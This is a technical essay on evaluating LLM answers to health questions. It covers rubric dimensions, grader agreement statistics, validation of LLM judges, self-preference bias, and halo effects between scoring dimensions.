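### Insightfulness

The last GlobalHealthAtlas dimension, insightfulness, scores whether an answer explains why something happens. An answer gets 2 for repeating facts without explanation, 3 for saying what happened but not how, and 6 for a standard explanation without depth. A 7 requires "deep insight", and a 10 requires "novel insight". Novelty is an odd criterion for health advice, because a new theory is more likely to be wrong than an established one.

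A basic explanation scores 5, and the scale's example is "it works better because it's new". This example explains nothing, since many new treatments are worse than old ones.

Because insightfulness overlaps with reasoning, an answer that doesn't explain why something happened loses points on both scales. But an answer can give evidence without a mechanism ("Trials show that this drug prevents strokes") or a mechanism without evidence ("This drug prevents strokes by stopping clots"). The reasoning score should therefore cover whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the insight score whether the answer gives a correct cause.

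The insight scale does not require the mechanism to be true. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these were linked to sudden death. The explanation was convincing, but in 1989 a trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths. An answer that recommended those two drugs and explained the mechanism well could have scored highly for insight.

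Short factual questions often leave no insight to measure. On the question about which country had the most boys using smokeless tobacco, all three published answers got 2 for insight. The grader criticised one for not explaining why Qatar's rate might be higher, though the question asked only for a country. The reference reasoning would also deserve a 2, because it only compares four percentages. The models also had instructions to keep their reasoning very brief.

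The evaluator should mark insightfulness "not applicable" unless the question asks for a reason or the reader needs one to act safely. REPQA's categories are a useful starting point. "Why is blood pressure called a 'silent killer'?" needs an explanation, unlike "What are the chemicals in cigarettes?" Someone who asks how to take an antibiotic may not ask why the doses should be evenly spaced, but a short explanation could help them decide what to do if they miss a dose.

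## Choosing graders and measuring their agreement

Evaluators usually choose physicians, public-health specialists, lay readers or LLM judges to apply the rubrics, but none of these types of grader suits every dimension.

| Grader | Can judge well | Can't judge well | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | clinical facts, treatment plans, dangerous omissions | whether a patient would understand the answer; other specialties | high |
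| Public-health specialists | causal claims about populations, guidance in their own country | treatment of an individual patient | high |
| Lay readers | whether they understood the answer and know what to do next | truth, omissions, agreement with guidance | moderate |
| LLM judges | whether an answer contains a listed point or matches a supplied text | omissions that nobody has listed; guidance newer than their training | very low |

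In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same grading took the experts more than two full days and the LLM judge under an hour.

In most published evaluations, clinicians grade every dimension. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded models' answers. They classed 26 as clinical and 45 as public health, which included patient education. In 51 studies, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. Only nine combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or students, although 27 assessed whether the answers were understandable. In some studies, clinicians rated comprehensibility or empathy on patients' behalf.

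Most of the panels were also small. Twenty-two studies had one or two graders, 25 had three to five, and 21 had six or more. The other three didn't clearly identify the graders or their specialities. Yang and colleagues cite five studies that reported problems such as graders interpreting the same criterion differently, struggling to choose between neighbouring scores, or having too little training.

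### Where graders disagree most

Few studies break physicians' disagreement down by dimension. In HealthBench, physicians judged whether answers met its consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties with no third grader to settle them. A statistical model that allowed for differences between criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but the data can't be used to measure how much because no physician graded the same case twice.

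Smaller studies give some idea of which dimensions are hardest to agree on. The two experts who checked answers for Feldman and colleagues agreed much more on completeness than on clarity. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters scored 5,364 answers to general, non-medical prompts on six dimensions. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two raters. Completeness and helpfulness were among the better dimensions, at 0.47.

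Completeness may be easier to agree on when the rubric ties it to a particular text, as Feldman's did. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, clinicians decided for themselves what was missing, and LLM judges did little better than chance at matching them. The judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90% of the incomplete answers would still have meant reading at least 90% of all the answers.

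Graders can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. When a judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. A hospital that used the judge's explanations to improve its chatbot would often fix something other than what the clinicians had objected to.

LLM judges do better on other tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and summarised how well judges agreed with experts in those that used three common statistics:

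| Statistic | Studies summarised | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The rows cover different studies, so they aren't comparable. Within a row, graders tended to agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. A judge that checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries agreed with experts on 89% of them, while agreement on the quality of mental-health counselling was 73%.

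The choice of human standard can matter as much as the choice of judge. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Counting a match with any expert as agreement inflates the judge's score, and adding experts makes a match more likely even if the judge is no better.

### What the agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree. It can be high merely because almost everything passes. Suppose two graders each check the same 100 criteria and mark 95 as met:

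| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: met | 91 | 4 |
| Grader A: not met | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 of the 100. But if each had picked 95 criteria at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

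The low kappa reflects a real problem, because each grader found five failures but they agreed on only one. If the purpose of grading is to find bad answers, the 92% agreement is very misleading.

However, a kappa based on so few failures is unstable. If the graders had agreed on two failures instead of one, with each still failing five answers, agreement would have risen only to 94%, but kappa would have risen to 0.37. It is therefore worth publishing the table of counts along with kappa, and including enough faulty answers to make the result meaningful.

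Real data show the same pattern. In a study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but alpha averaged 0.28 because most answers received high scores. Li and colleagues describe a study in which a judge and experts agreed on 80% of verdicts, but kappa was 0.59.

For scale ratings, many evaluators use an intraclass correlation, or ICC. One version measures consistency, which means whether two graders' scores rise and fall together by the same amounts. Another measures absolute agreement, which means whether the scores are the same. Suppose a judge always scores 1.4 points higher than an expert:

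| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Judge | 4.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 9.4 |

The consistency ICC and an ordinary correlation are both 1, while the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.82. The consistency version is suitable if the evaluator only wants to rank answers. But if a hospital reviews answers scoring below 7, answer 3 would wrongly escape review under this judge's scores.

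The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between two graders' scores, here 1.4 points. The mean signed error averages the differences with their plus and minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the two are equal, as in this example, every error is in the same direction, and subtracting 1.4 from the judge's scores would correct the bias. If the signed error is near zero but the absolute error is 1.4, the errors are scattered in both directions and subtracting a constant won't help.

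### The GlobalHealthAtlas evaluator

Yan and colleagues needed a grader for tens of thousands of answers, so they trained one. A small model that runs on the team's own computers is cheap, and its owners can keep it unchanged, whereas a company may update or withdraw a commercial model. They built it as follows:

1. Ten language models produced 5,422 answers to questions from the dataset.
2. Two larger models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each answer on the six dimensions.
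3. If their scores differed by no more than 2 points on every dimension, and their averages by no more than 1.5, the team kept Qwen's scores.
4. Otherwise GPT-5 scored the answer too. If its scores were close to those of one of the two models, the team kept that model's scores.
5. If GPT-5 was close to neither, the answer went to human experts.
6. The team used the resulting scores to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

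Qwen3-Max supplied 85.4% of the final labels, DeepSeek 3.7% and human review 10.9%. The new evaluator therefore learned mainly to imitate Qwen3-Max.

Comparing two models removes some erratic scores, but it can't remove a consistent bias. If Qwen scored every answer one point too high and DeepSeek scored them all correctly, every answer would pass the check and keep Qwen's inflated score. Yan and colleagues argue mathematically that the procedure reduces random variation, but their argument assumes that the models' errors are independent and average zero. Models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

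The training answers weren't very diverse either. Just over half came from Qwen models, and the rest from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta models, although the evaluator later graded models from all four.

#### How well it matches experts

To test the evaluator, experts from a medical school scored 100 answers without knowing which models had written them. These are some of the results:

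| Grader | Mean absolute error | ICC | Same score in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalHealthAtlas evaluator | 1.426 | 0.974 | 55% |
| Qwen-Plus | 1.422 | 0.959 | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.438 | 0.973 | 31% |
| Qwen3-Max, the main source of labels | 1.483 | 0.959 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 1.734 | 0.913 | 33% |

Qwen-Plus has a slightly lower mean error than the evaluator, although the paper reports the evaluator's as the lowest. The difference of 0.004 points is meaningless, and so is the evaluator's lead of 0.012 over GPT-5-mini. The table does support the claims that fine-tuning reduced the base model's error by about 0.3 points and that the evaluator repeats its own scores more often than the other graders do. Repeatability is useful, but repeatable scores can still be wrong.

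The evaluator's error may also come from a different number of answers than GPT-5-mini's. With 100 answers and six whole-number scores for each, the mean error should be a whole number divided by 600. GPT-5-mini's 1.4383 fits (863/600), but the evaluator's 1.4259 doesn't, though it would fit 90 answers (770/540). If the experts gave only whole numbers, the two models probably weren't tested on the same set.

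The ICC of 0.97 suggests much closer agreement than a mean error of 1.43 points on a ten-point scale does. Yan and colleagues say their main ICC formula measures absolute agreement, but they print the consistency version, which ignores constant bias.

Constant bias can't fully explain the gap, though. A constant bias can't be larger than the mean absolute error, so it accounts for at most 1.43², or about 2.03, of the mean squared error of 4.13. At least half of the squared error must therefore be scatter. With this much scatter, the printed formula can't give more than about 0.96 when applied to all the individual scores together, even if the experts gave only zeros and tens. If both sets of scores had a more ordinary standard deviation of 3 points, the limit would be about 0.88.

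The team must have calculated the 0.97 in some other way. They may have used each answer's average over the six dimensions, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They also define a multivariate ICC, which combines the six dimensions, and the table doesn't show which ICC it contains.

The multivariate formula would be a poor basis for the claim, because two graders who scored at random could appear to agree almost perfectly. When two graders' scores are unrelated, about half of the variation in each dimension comes from differences between the graders. With six dimensions, the formula in effect multiplies six of these halves together and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 0.98.

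The benchmark's rankings can still be informative with a mean error of 1.43, because random errors largely cancel when a model's average covers thousands of answers. But errors that favour one model would remain in the average, and the top two models are only 0.40 points apart. To trust the ranking, a reader would need the signed error for each model and dimension, whereas the table gives a single error for each grader. Yan and colleagues describe the experts' agreement with one another as high, but they don't report the typical gap between two experts' scores for comparison with the 1.43.

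Another test does separate two of the dimensions. The evaluator and GPT-5 both scored 100 answers that GPT-5 had written to MedQA questions:

| | Reasoning | Terminology |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's average | 8.12 | 7.65 |
| GPT-5's average | 8.18 | 8.15 |
| Correlation | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The graders' averages nearly match on reasoning but differ by half a point on terminology, so one overall correction wouldn't suit both dimensions. The test doesn't show which grader was right, because no person scored the answers and GPT-5 was grading its own answers.

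### Favouring their own family

Detecting self-preference is harder than it sounds. A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be biased, or its answers may really be the best. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the two by using human scores as a measure of quality. They had nine models answer 596 prompts and judge one another's answers, then fitted an equation that can be simplified to:

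judge's score = baseline + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

The baseline accounts for a judge that scores all models leniently. If two answers have the same human score and the judge rates its own higher, the difference counts as a bonus.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Judges from the GPT and Claude families also favoured other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed unusually strong self-preference on logical correctness, the dimension closest to accuracy. Because the bias varies by dimension, it needs to be checked separately for each one.

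The bonuses were small. The researchers compare them to a difference of 0.02 on a scale where most models averaged between 0.90 and 1. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, that is about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, half the gap between the top two models on GlobalHealthAtlas. The models are old and the prompts weren't medical, so these figures don't apply directly to a current health benchmark.

The study also did not test Qwen. GlobalHealthAtlas fine-tuned both its evaluator and its public-health model from Qwen3-8B, so family preference is an obvious risk there. The public-health model beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by 0.25 points, and a bias of 0.2 would explain most of that lead. Human scores for a few hundred answers from each model would help determine whether the evaluator has such a bias.

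A judge from the same family may also miss the errors that its relatives make, because they share gaps in their knowledge. Li and colleagues note this risk and found that 90 of their 134 studies used OpenAI models as judges. Using judges from several companies helps, as long as they don't all have the same gap. (Zheng and colleagues use two judges for ClinConsensus.)

Li and colleagues also describe judges that mistake fluent writing for accuracy, clear organisation for completeness, or a confident tone for expertise. Such mistakes can produce a halo effect, in which one good quality raises scores on several dimensions.

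### Verdicts that are predictable from the rubric

A judge should need to read an answer to decide whether it meets a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts without seeing the answers. They had four small models answer HealthBench questions, used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, and trained the classifier on the text of the criteria and the judge's verdicts.

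The classifier's balanced accuracy on new criteria was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on met and unmet criteria, so always guessing the more common verdict gives only 50%.

This result shows that a judge could appear fairly accurate by learning which criteria models tend to fail. It doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder than others. An experienced physician could also guess that a weak model will probably fail to give the exact dose of a rare drug, and would usually be right.

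Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer intended to meet it and one intended to violate it. A good judge should pass the first and fail the second:

| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Both answers passed | 107 | 21.7% | 25% |
| Both answers failed | 112 | 22.7% | 25% |
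| Both wrong | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |

The judge was right on about 60% of individual verdicts, only slightly better than guessing. Some of the errors may come from Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the answers, although the researchers checked its output by hand.

They also kept the answers the same and reversed the criteria. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. This result is harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. An answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". The judge marked both versions as unmet in most of the pairs.

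The judge was a small model from 2024, so the results are little evidence about the best current models. They are more worrying for evaluators who use small models to save money. The GlobalHealthAtlas evaluator is about the same size, though fine-tuning may have made its scores depend more on the answers. Evaluators should run the paired-answer test on a small judge before relying on it.

### A validation procedure for each dimension

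An average over all dimensions can hide a judge that is good at accuracy and useless at completeness. The evaluator should therefore go through these steps separately for each dimension:

1. Choose people who can judge it. Use clinicians for dangerous omissions, specialists with local knowledge for public-health guidance, and intended readers for clarity.

2. Collect two sets of answers. A random sample shows how the judge performs in ordinary use. A second set should contain at least 50 answers that fail on this dimension, with planted faults if necessary. If the judge catches 80% of 50 failures, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With ten failures it would be about 25.

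3. Train the graders on examples that aren't in either set, including borderline ones. Then have at least three people score each answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also mixed in answers with obvious faults and removed raters who repeatedly missed them.

4. Measure how well the people agree before looking at the judge. Have each of them regrade about 20 answers two weeks later to see how consistent they are with themselves. If agreement is poor, rewrite the rubric, because there is no reliable standard to compare the judge with.

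5. Compare the judge with each person in turn, using the same statistics as for the people. For criteria, publish the table of counts, kappa and the share of failures caught. For scales, publish the mean signed error, the mean absolute error and an absolute-agreement ICC.

6. Read the reasons for about 30 verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree. If the judge keeps objecting to something else, don't use its explanations, and treat its agreement with the experts as partly luck.

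7. Look for the known faults. Give the judge pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet the criterion. Compare its signed errors for models from its own family with those for other models.

8. Decide what to do with the judge, using limits set before the test. A reasonable requirement is that it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, and that it catches most serious failures. Repeat the test whenever the judge or its instructions change.

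The results might lead to different decisions for different dimensions, as in this invented example:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between experts or readers | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Kappa between judge and people | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Failures the judge caught | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Decision | use the judge, with spot checks | have clinicians grade it, or give the judge a list of key points and test again | rewrite the rubric |

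## Testing whether the dimensions measure different things

If six scores always rise and fall together, five of them are redundant. A reader who sees 8 for accuracy, 8 for reasoning and 8 for completeness may assume that the grader checked each one separately, even if all three scores came from one favourable impression.

Scores on different dimensions can be correlated for several reasons. The rubrics may overlap, so that one fault lowers the score on more than one scale. The qualities themselves may be correlated, because a model that is strong in a subject tends to give answers that are both accurate and complete. The grader's overall impression of an answer may also influence the separate scores, which is called the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and leadership were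 more strongly correlated than the qualities themselves could plausibly be.

### Overlap between rubrics

Yan and colleagues call the six GlobalHealthAtlas dimensions "orthogonal", which in statistics means uncorrelated, but they don't report correlations between the scores. They describe an appendix as a theoretical analysis of the "orthogonal multi-dimensional evaluator", though its two proofs are about filtering the questions and reaching consensus among graders.

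The wording of the scales makes uncorrelated scores unlikely:

| Fault in the answer | Scales that penalise it, with the level |
|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | accuracy (2), reasoning (2), consensus (2) |
| Most important figure missing | accuracy (4), completeness (5 or 6) |
| Says what happens but not why | reasoning (6), insightfulness (3) |
| Imprecise wording | accuracy (5 or 6), terminology (2) |

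If an answer would otherwise get 9 on every scale, one dangerous sentence could lower three scores to 2 and the average by 3.5 points.

The grader's instructions also begin with a general scale for all six dimensions, on which a 10 means "Perfect alignment, expert terminology, and flawless logic". A grader following this literally would have to consider terminology and logic before giving full marks for completeness.

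Other medical studies have the same problem. *A clinician-based comparative study of large language models in answering medical questions*, which is about asthma, defines correctness as agreement with guidelines and the doctors' clinical experience, and completeness as thoroughness compared with the same two standards. It also gives a response 0 if the model was unable to answer. If that 0 applies on every dimension, a few such responses could make the scores correlate strongly even if they were unrelated in the other answers.

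### One wrong country, six scores

A GlobalHealthAtlas question shows how scores become entangled. It asks which of four countries in the Americas reported all four indicators of tobacco use in its latest survey: all tobacco, smoked tobacco, cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. The reference answer is Brazil. Three models got it wrong:

| | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The team's public-health model |
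|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Chile | Argentina | Canada |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Completeness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Consensus | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Terminology | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Insightfulness | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Here the grader scored terminology separately from accuracy, as it should. All three models answered incorrectly, but the grader gave them credit for discussing tobacco surveys in suitable professional language.

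The consensus scores don't separate properly. Each model made a comparable factual error about which country had reported what. The grader gave GLM-4.7 a 2 for contradicting documents from the World Health Organization and its regional office. It also noted that the public-health model contradicted the actual data, but gave it a 7 for following general principles of surveillance. These two models have identical scores on the other five dimensions, so the whole difference between their averages, 3.17 and 4.00, comes from this inconsistency. (The smoking-cessation question produced a similar gap.)

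Reasoning and completeness mostly repeat the accuracy score. The grader justified the public-health model's reasoning score by citing "major factual errors", and its completeness score by saying that the answer omitted the fact that Brazil was correct. It gave the same reasoning score to Kimi, which concluded in its chain of thought that the answer was Canada and then answered Argentina. A reasoning score that measured something other than accuracy should probably have distinguished that mistake from the others.

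Accuracy also seems to have affected the insightfulness score. The grader wrote that GLM-4.7's insight was "undermined by factual error", although the insightfulness scale doesn't include truth as a criterion. That looks like a halo effect, but we can't tell from a single question how common it is.

### Telling halo from real correlation

One way to detect a halo effect is to compare scores within and between graders. Suppose two physicians each score the same 200 answers for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between the two dimensions is 0.70 within each physician's scores, but 0.45 between one physician's accuracy scores and the other's completeness scores. The answers are the same, so the difference must come from the graders. It may be a halo effect, or each physician may interpret both rubrics in their own way.

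The remaining 0.45 could come from a real association, overlapping rubrics, or a halo effect that both physicians share, for example if fluent writing impresses them equally. Comparing graders can't separate these explanations, but editing the answers can help.

Mixing answers from different models can also create a correlation between dimensions. In *Evaluating Chinese large language models for HIV/AIDS health information*, HuatuoGPT-II had lower average scores than four general-purpose models for accuracy, completeness and caring. Pooling all the answers would make these dimensions correlate partly because HuatuoGPT-II scored lower on all three, so the correlations are worth calculating separately for each model.

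That study also shows why separate calculations may not be enough. Between 86% and 98% of the general-purpose models' answers got full marks for completeness. When a score hardly varies, its correlation with anything else will be unstable and probably low, whether or not the grader can tell the qualities apart.

### Correlations and unreliable scores

The simplest test is a correlation matrix, which shows the correlation between every pair of dimensions. Pairs with high correlations need a closer look. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* used this test in a pilot with 40 caregivers. The researchers first calculated each dimension's variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other dimensions together predict it. Several dimensions scored above 5, meaning the others predicted more than 80% of their variation. Among these, the strongly correlated pairs,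 such as trust and credibility, also had overlapping definitions.

Low correlations are harder to interpret, because random errors in scoring weaken them. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without those errors:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of a score's variation that isn't random error. Suppose accuracy and completeness have an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.65. Correcting for random error raises the correlation to 0.60 ÷ √(0.70 × 0.65), or about 0.89. The estimated share of variation that the two scores have in common rises from 36% (0.60²) to 79%, so two dimensions that looked fairly distinct may be almost the same.

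The correction is sensitive to its inputs. If both reliabilities were 0.10 lower, the result would be 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation. Several precautions help:

- Use a separate reliability for each dimension. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found values from 0.40 to 0.89 on one set of general, non-medical answers, depending on the judge and the criterion.
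- Estimate the reliabilities from the same answers as the correlation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a reliability figure depends partly on the answers in the sample, so it doesn't describe the judge alone.
- Match the number of graders. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), the reliability of accuracy scores was 0.79 for the average of five physicians, which implies only about 0.43 for one physician.
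- Correlate scores from different graders. The formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated, but a halo effect pushes both in the same direction. Applied to one grader's scores, the correction would make the halo look like an even stronger real association.

### Factor analysis of medical rubrics

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying qualities, called factors, that could produce all the correlations among the dimensions. Each dimension has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely its scores follow that factor. If every dimension loads strongly on the same factor, the separate scores add little to a single overall score.

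This happened with QAMAI, a rubric for medical answers. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool*, had 27 head and neck surgeons rate 30 answers from ChatGPT on six scales. The 792 sets of ratings produced one factor, which explained 51.1% of the variation:

| Scale | Loading |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.856 |
| Relevance | 0.772 |
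| Accuracy | 0.743 |
| Completeness | 0.719 |
| Clarity | 0.681 |
| Sources | 0.449 |

In a one-factor model, the expected correlation between two scales is the product of their loadings. For accuracy and completeness, that is 0.743 × 0.719, or 0.53. The sources scale has the lowest loading, so it may carry the most separate information, although some of what it doesn't share with the other scales is random error.

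Vaira and colleagues wanted this result, because they designed QAMAI to measure one overall quality by adding up six scores. It is a problem for an evaluator who wants a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't prove that the surgeons couldn't tell accuracy from completeness. The analysis evidently treated the 792 sets of ratings as separate observations, so surgeons who were generous on every scale would have strengthened the common factor. All the answers also came from one model with instructions to be exhaustive, so few were, for example, accurate but very incomplete.

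A rubric for summaries of patients' records, the PDSQI-9, gave a different result. Its developers instructed models to make mistakes, such as inventing or leaving out facts, so that the summaries would vary widely in quality. Seven physicians rated the summaries. In their ratings, accuracy loaded on one factor (0.978) and thoroughness on another (0.711).

This suggests that physicians can separate accuracy from completeness when the material gives them a reason to. However, the developers kept four factors, although only two met the common rule of having an eigenvalue above 1, which means that a factor explains more variation than a single scale does. They also used varimax rotation, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated. The separation in the loadings is therefore partly a product of the analysis. Summarising records is also a different task from answering questions.

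A factor analysis of human scores doesn't show how an LLM judge uses the same rubric. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared the structure of human and LLM ratings of feedback to students. The structures were similar for safety and motivation but differed for several aspects of teaching. An evaluator who plans to use an LLM judge should therefore repeat the analysis on the judge's scores.

### Changing one quality at a time

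Editing answers gives more direct evidence, because the evaluator controls which quality changes. For each of about 50 good answers, the evaluator makes several copies with one edit each, and a grader who doesn't know about the edits scores every copy. These are invented results for average changes on a ten-point scale:

| Edit | Accuracy | Completeness | Terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply a dose by ten | −4.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
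| Delete a warning | −0.3 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| Replace technical terms with plain, correct ones | −1.3 | −0.1 | −3.8 |
| Reword without changing anything important | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The last row shows how much scores change by chance. Deleting a warning lowers completeness and barely changes the other scores, as it should. But a wrong dose lowers the terminology score by 1.6 points, although every technical term is still correct. If the rubric doesn't mention doses under terminology, this is probably a halo effect. The 1.3-point drop in the accuracy score for plain language may instead come from the rubric, since some accuracy scales penalise loose wording.

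Some edits should lower more than one score. A wrong dose, for example, should lower both the accuracy and consensus scores, because it also contradicts current guidance. The evaluator needs to write down the expected changes before seeing the results, because it's easy to find a reason for any pattern afterward.

### CorrGap

Clean edits are hard to make for some qualities, such as relevance. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, proposed a measure that needs no edits and instead uses texts that people have already scored on every dimension.

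Consider an answer that is fluent and complete but gives a wrong dose. A judge that scores accuracy by general impression will rate it too highly. The same judge may do well on answers that are good at everything or bad at everything, because there the general impression happens to match the accuracy. The measure, CorrGap, compares the judge's performance on these two kinds of text:

1. Choose a dimension to test, such as accuracy, and convert the human scores on every dimension to percentiles.
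2. For each text, find the difference between its accuracy percentile and the average of its other percentiles.
3. Among texts with the same human accuracy score, put the half with the largest differences in an "uneven" group and the rest in an "even" group. Do this for every score and combine the groups.
4. Calculate the correlation between the judge's accuracy scores and the human ones in each group. CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations.

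The third step groups by score because the correlations aren't comparable if one group has a much wider range of scores. The researchers also split the texts at random 1,000 times to see whether a gap could be due to chance.

FActScore, which splits text into claims and leaves little room for good style to raise the score, served as a check on the CorrGap measure. Its CorrGap for factual consistency in news summaries was 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Judges that wrote an explanation before giving a score had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22 on the same dimension, all significant.

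Li and Chaturvedi then tested ten models as judges, with up to three prompting methods each, on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Average gaps ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, and every judge had a significant gap on at least some dimensions. Wherever a gap was significant, the judge did worse on the uneven texts.

Larger models weren't necessarily better at distinguishing the dimensions. Among judges that explained their scores, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.27 to 0.42, but the gap also rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18. A judge can therefore agree more with people overall and still have as much trouble with the texts for which separate scores are most useful.

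CorrGap treats the human scores as correct, although people are also subject to the halo effect. The researchers found that human graders agreed about equally well on the even and uneven texts, and concluded that halo was unlikely to have affected the human scores much. This is only partly reassuring, because graders who share the same halo would also agree. Uneven texts may also be harder to score for other reasons. The results establish a weakness worth testing for in medical judges, but do not show how large it would be in them.

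### Are judges worse than people?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared halo in LLM judges and trained people. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and rules before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five skills, and the study also used 1,400 English essays.

Raw correlations between the skill scores were high, from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges, but this may partly reflect that good writers are often good at several skills. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to estimate each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill, then subtracted the estimates from the actual scores. The halo figure is the average correlation between the remainders.

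| Comparison | LLM judges | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on Portuguese essays, people on English ones | average 0.26, range 0.15–0.49 | average 0.15, range 0.00–0.26 |
| Added later: same English essays, set 7 | median 0.19, range 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Added later: same English essays, set 8 | median 0.37, range 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, the judges had less halo, and no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone person in either set. The planned comparison had suggested that judges had more halo than people, but the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics. The difference between their unrounded averages in that comparison was 0.116, just above the plan's threshold of 0.10.

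Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was unplanned and came after the first result was known. The human halo values also depended heavily on the method. They were 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only human scores, and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same people when it also included the judges' scores. Halo values from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

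*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also found that judges were similar to experts in how separately they scored different criteria. Two LLM judges scored summaries on four criteria. The average agreement between criteria was 0.34 for one judge and 0.21 for the other, compared with 0.27 for experts. A lower figure means the scores were more separate. The judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts, though, so similar averages don't mean that they made the same distinctions.

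Fluency is a poorer guide to the other qualities of a medical answer than to those of an essay or summary. An essay with weak grammar may well have a weak argument too, but a language model can recommend a lethal dose in fluent prose. A grader who relies on fluency could therefore do more damage when scoring medical answers.

### Remedies

Rewriting the rubrics is the cheapest remedy for overlap, but it doesn't affect halo, for which evaluators have tried several other methods.

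**One dimension per call.** The GlobalHealthAtlas grader gives all six scores in one response, so its accuracy score and explanation are in front of it when it scores reasoning. Sunkavalli tested separate calls for each skill on six cheap judges. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Li and Chaturvedi got less consistent results with CorrGap, averaged over their four tasks:

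| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions in one call | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| One dimension per call | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| One per call, with instructions to ignore the others | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
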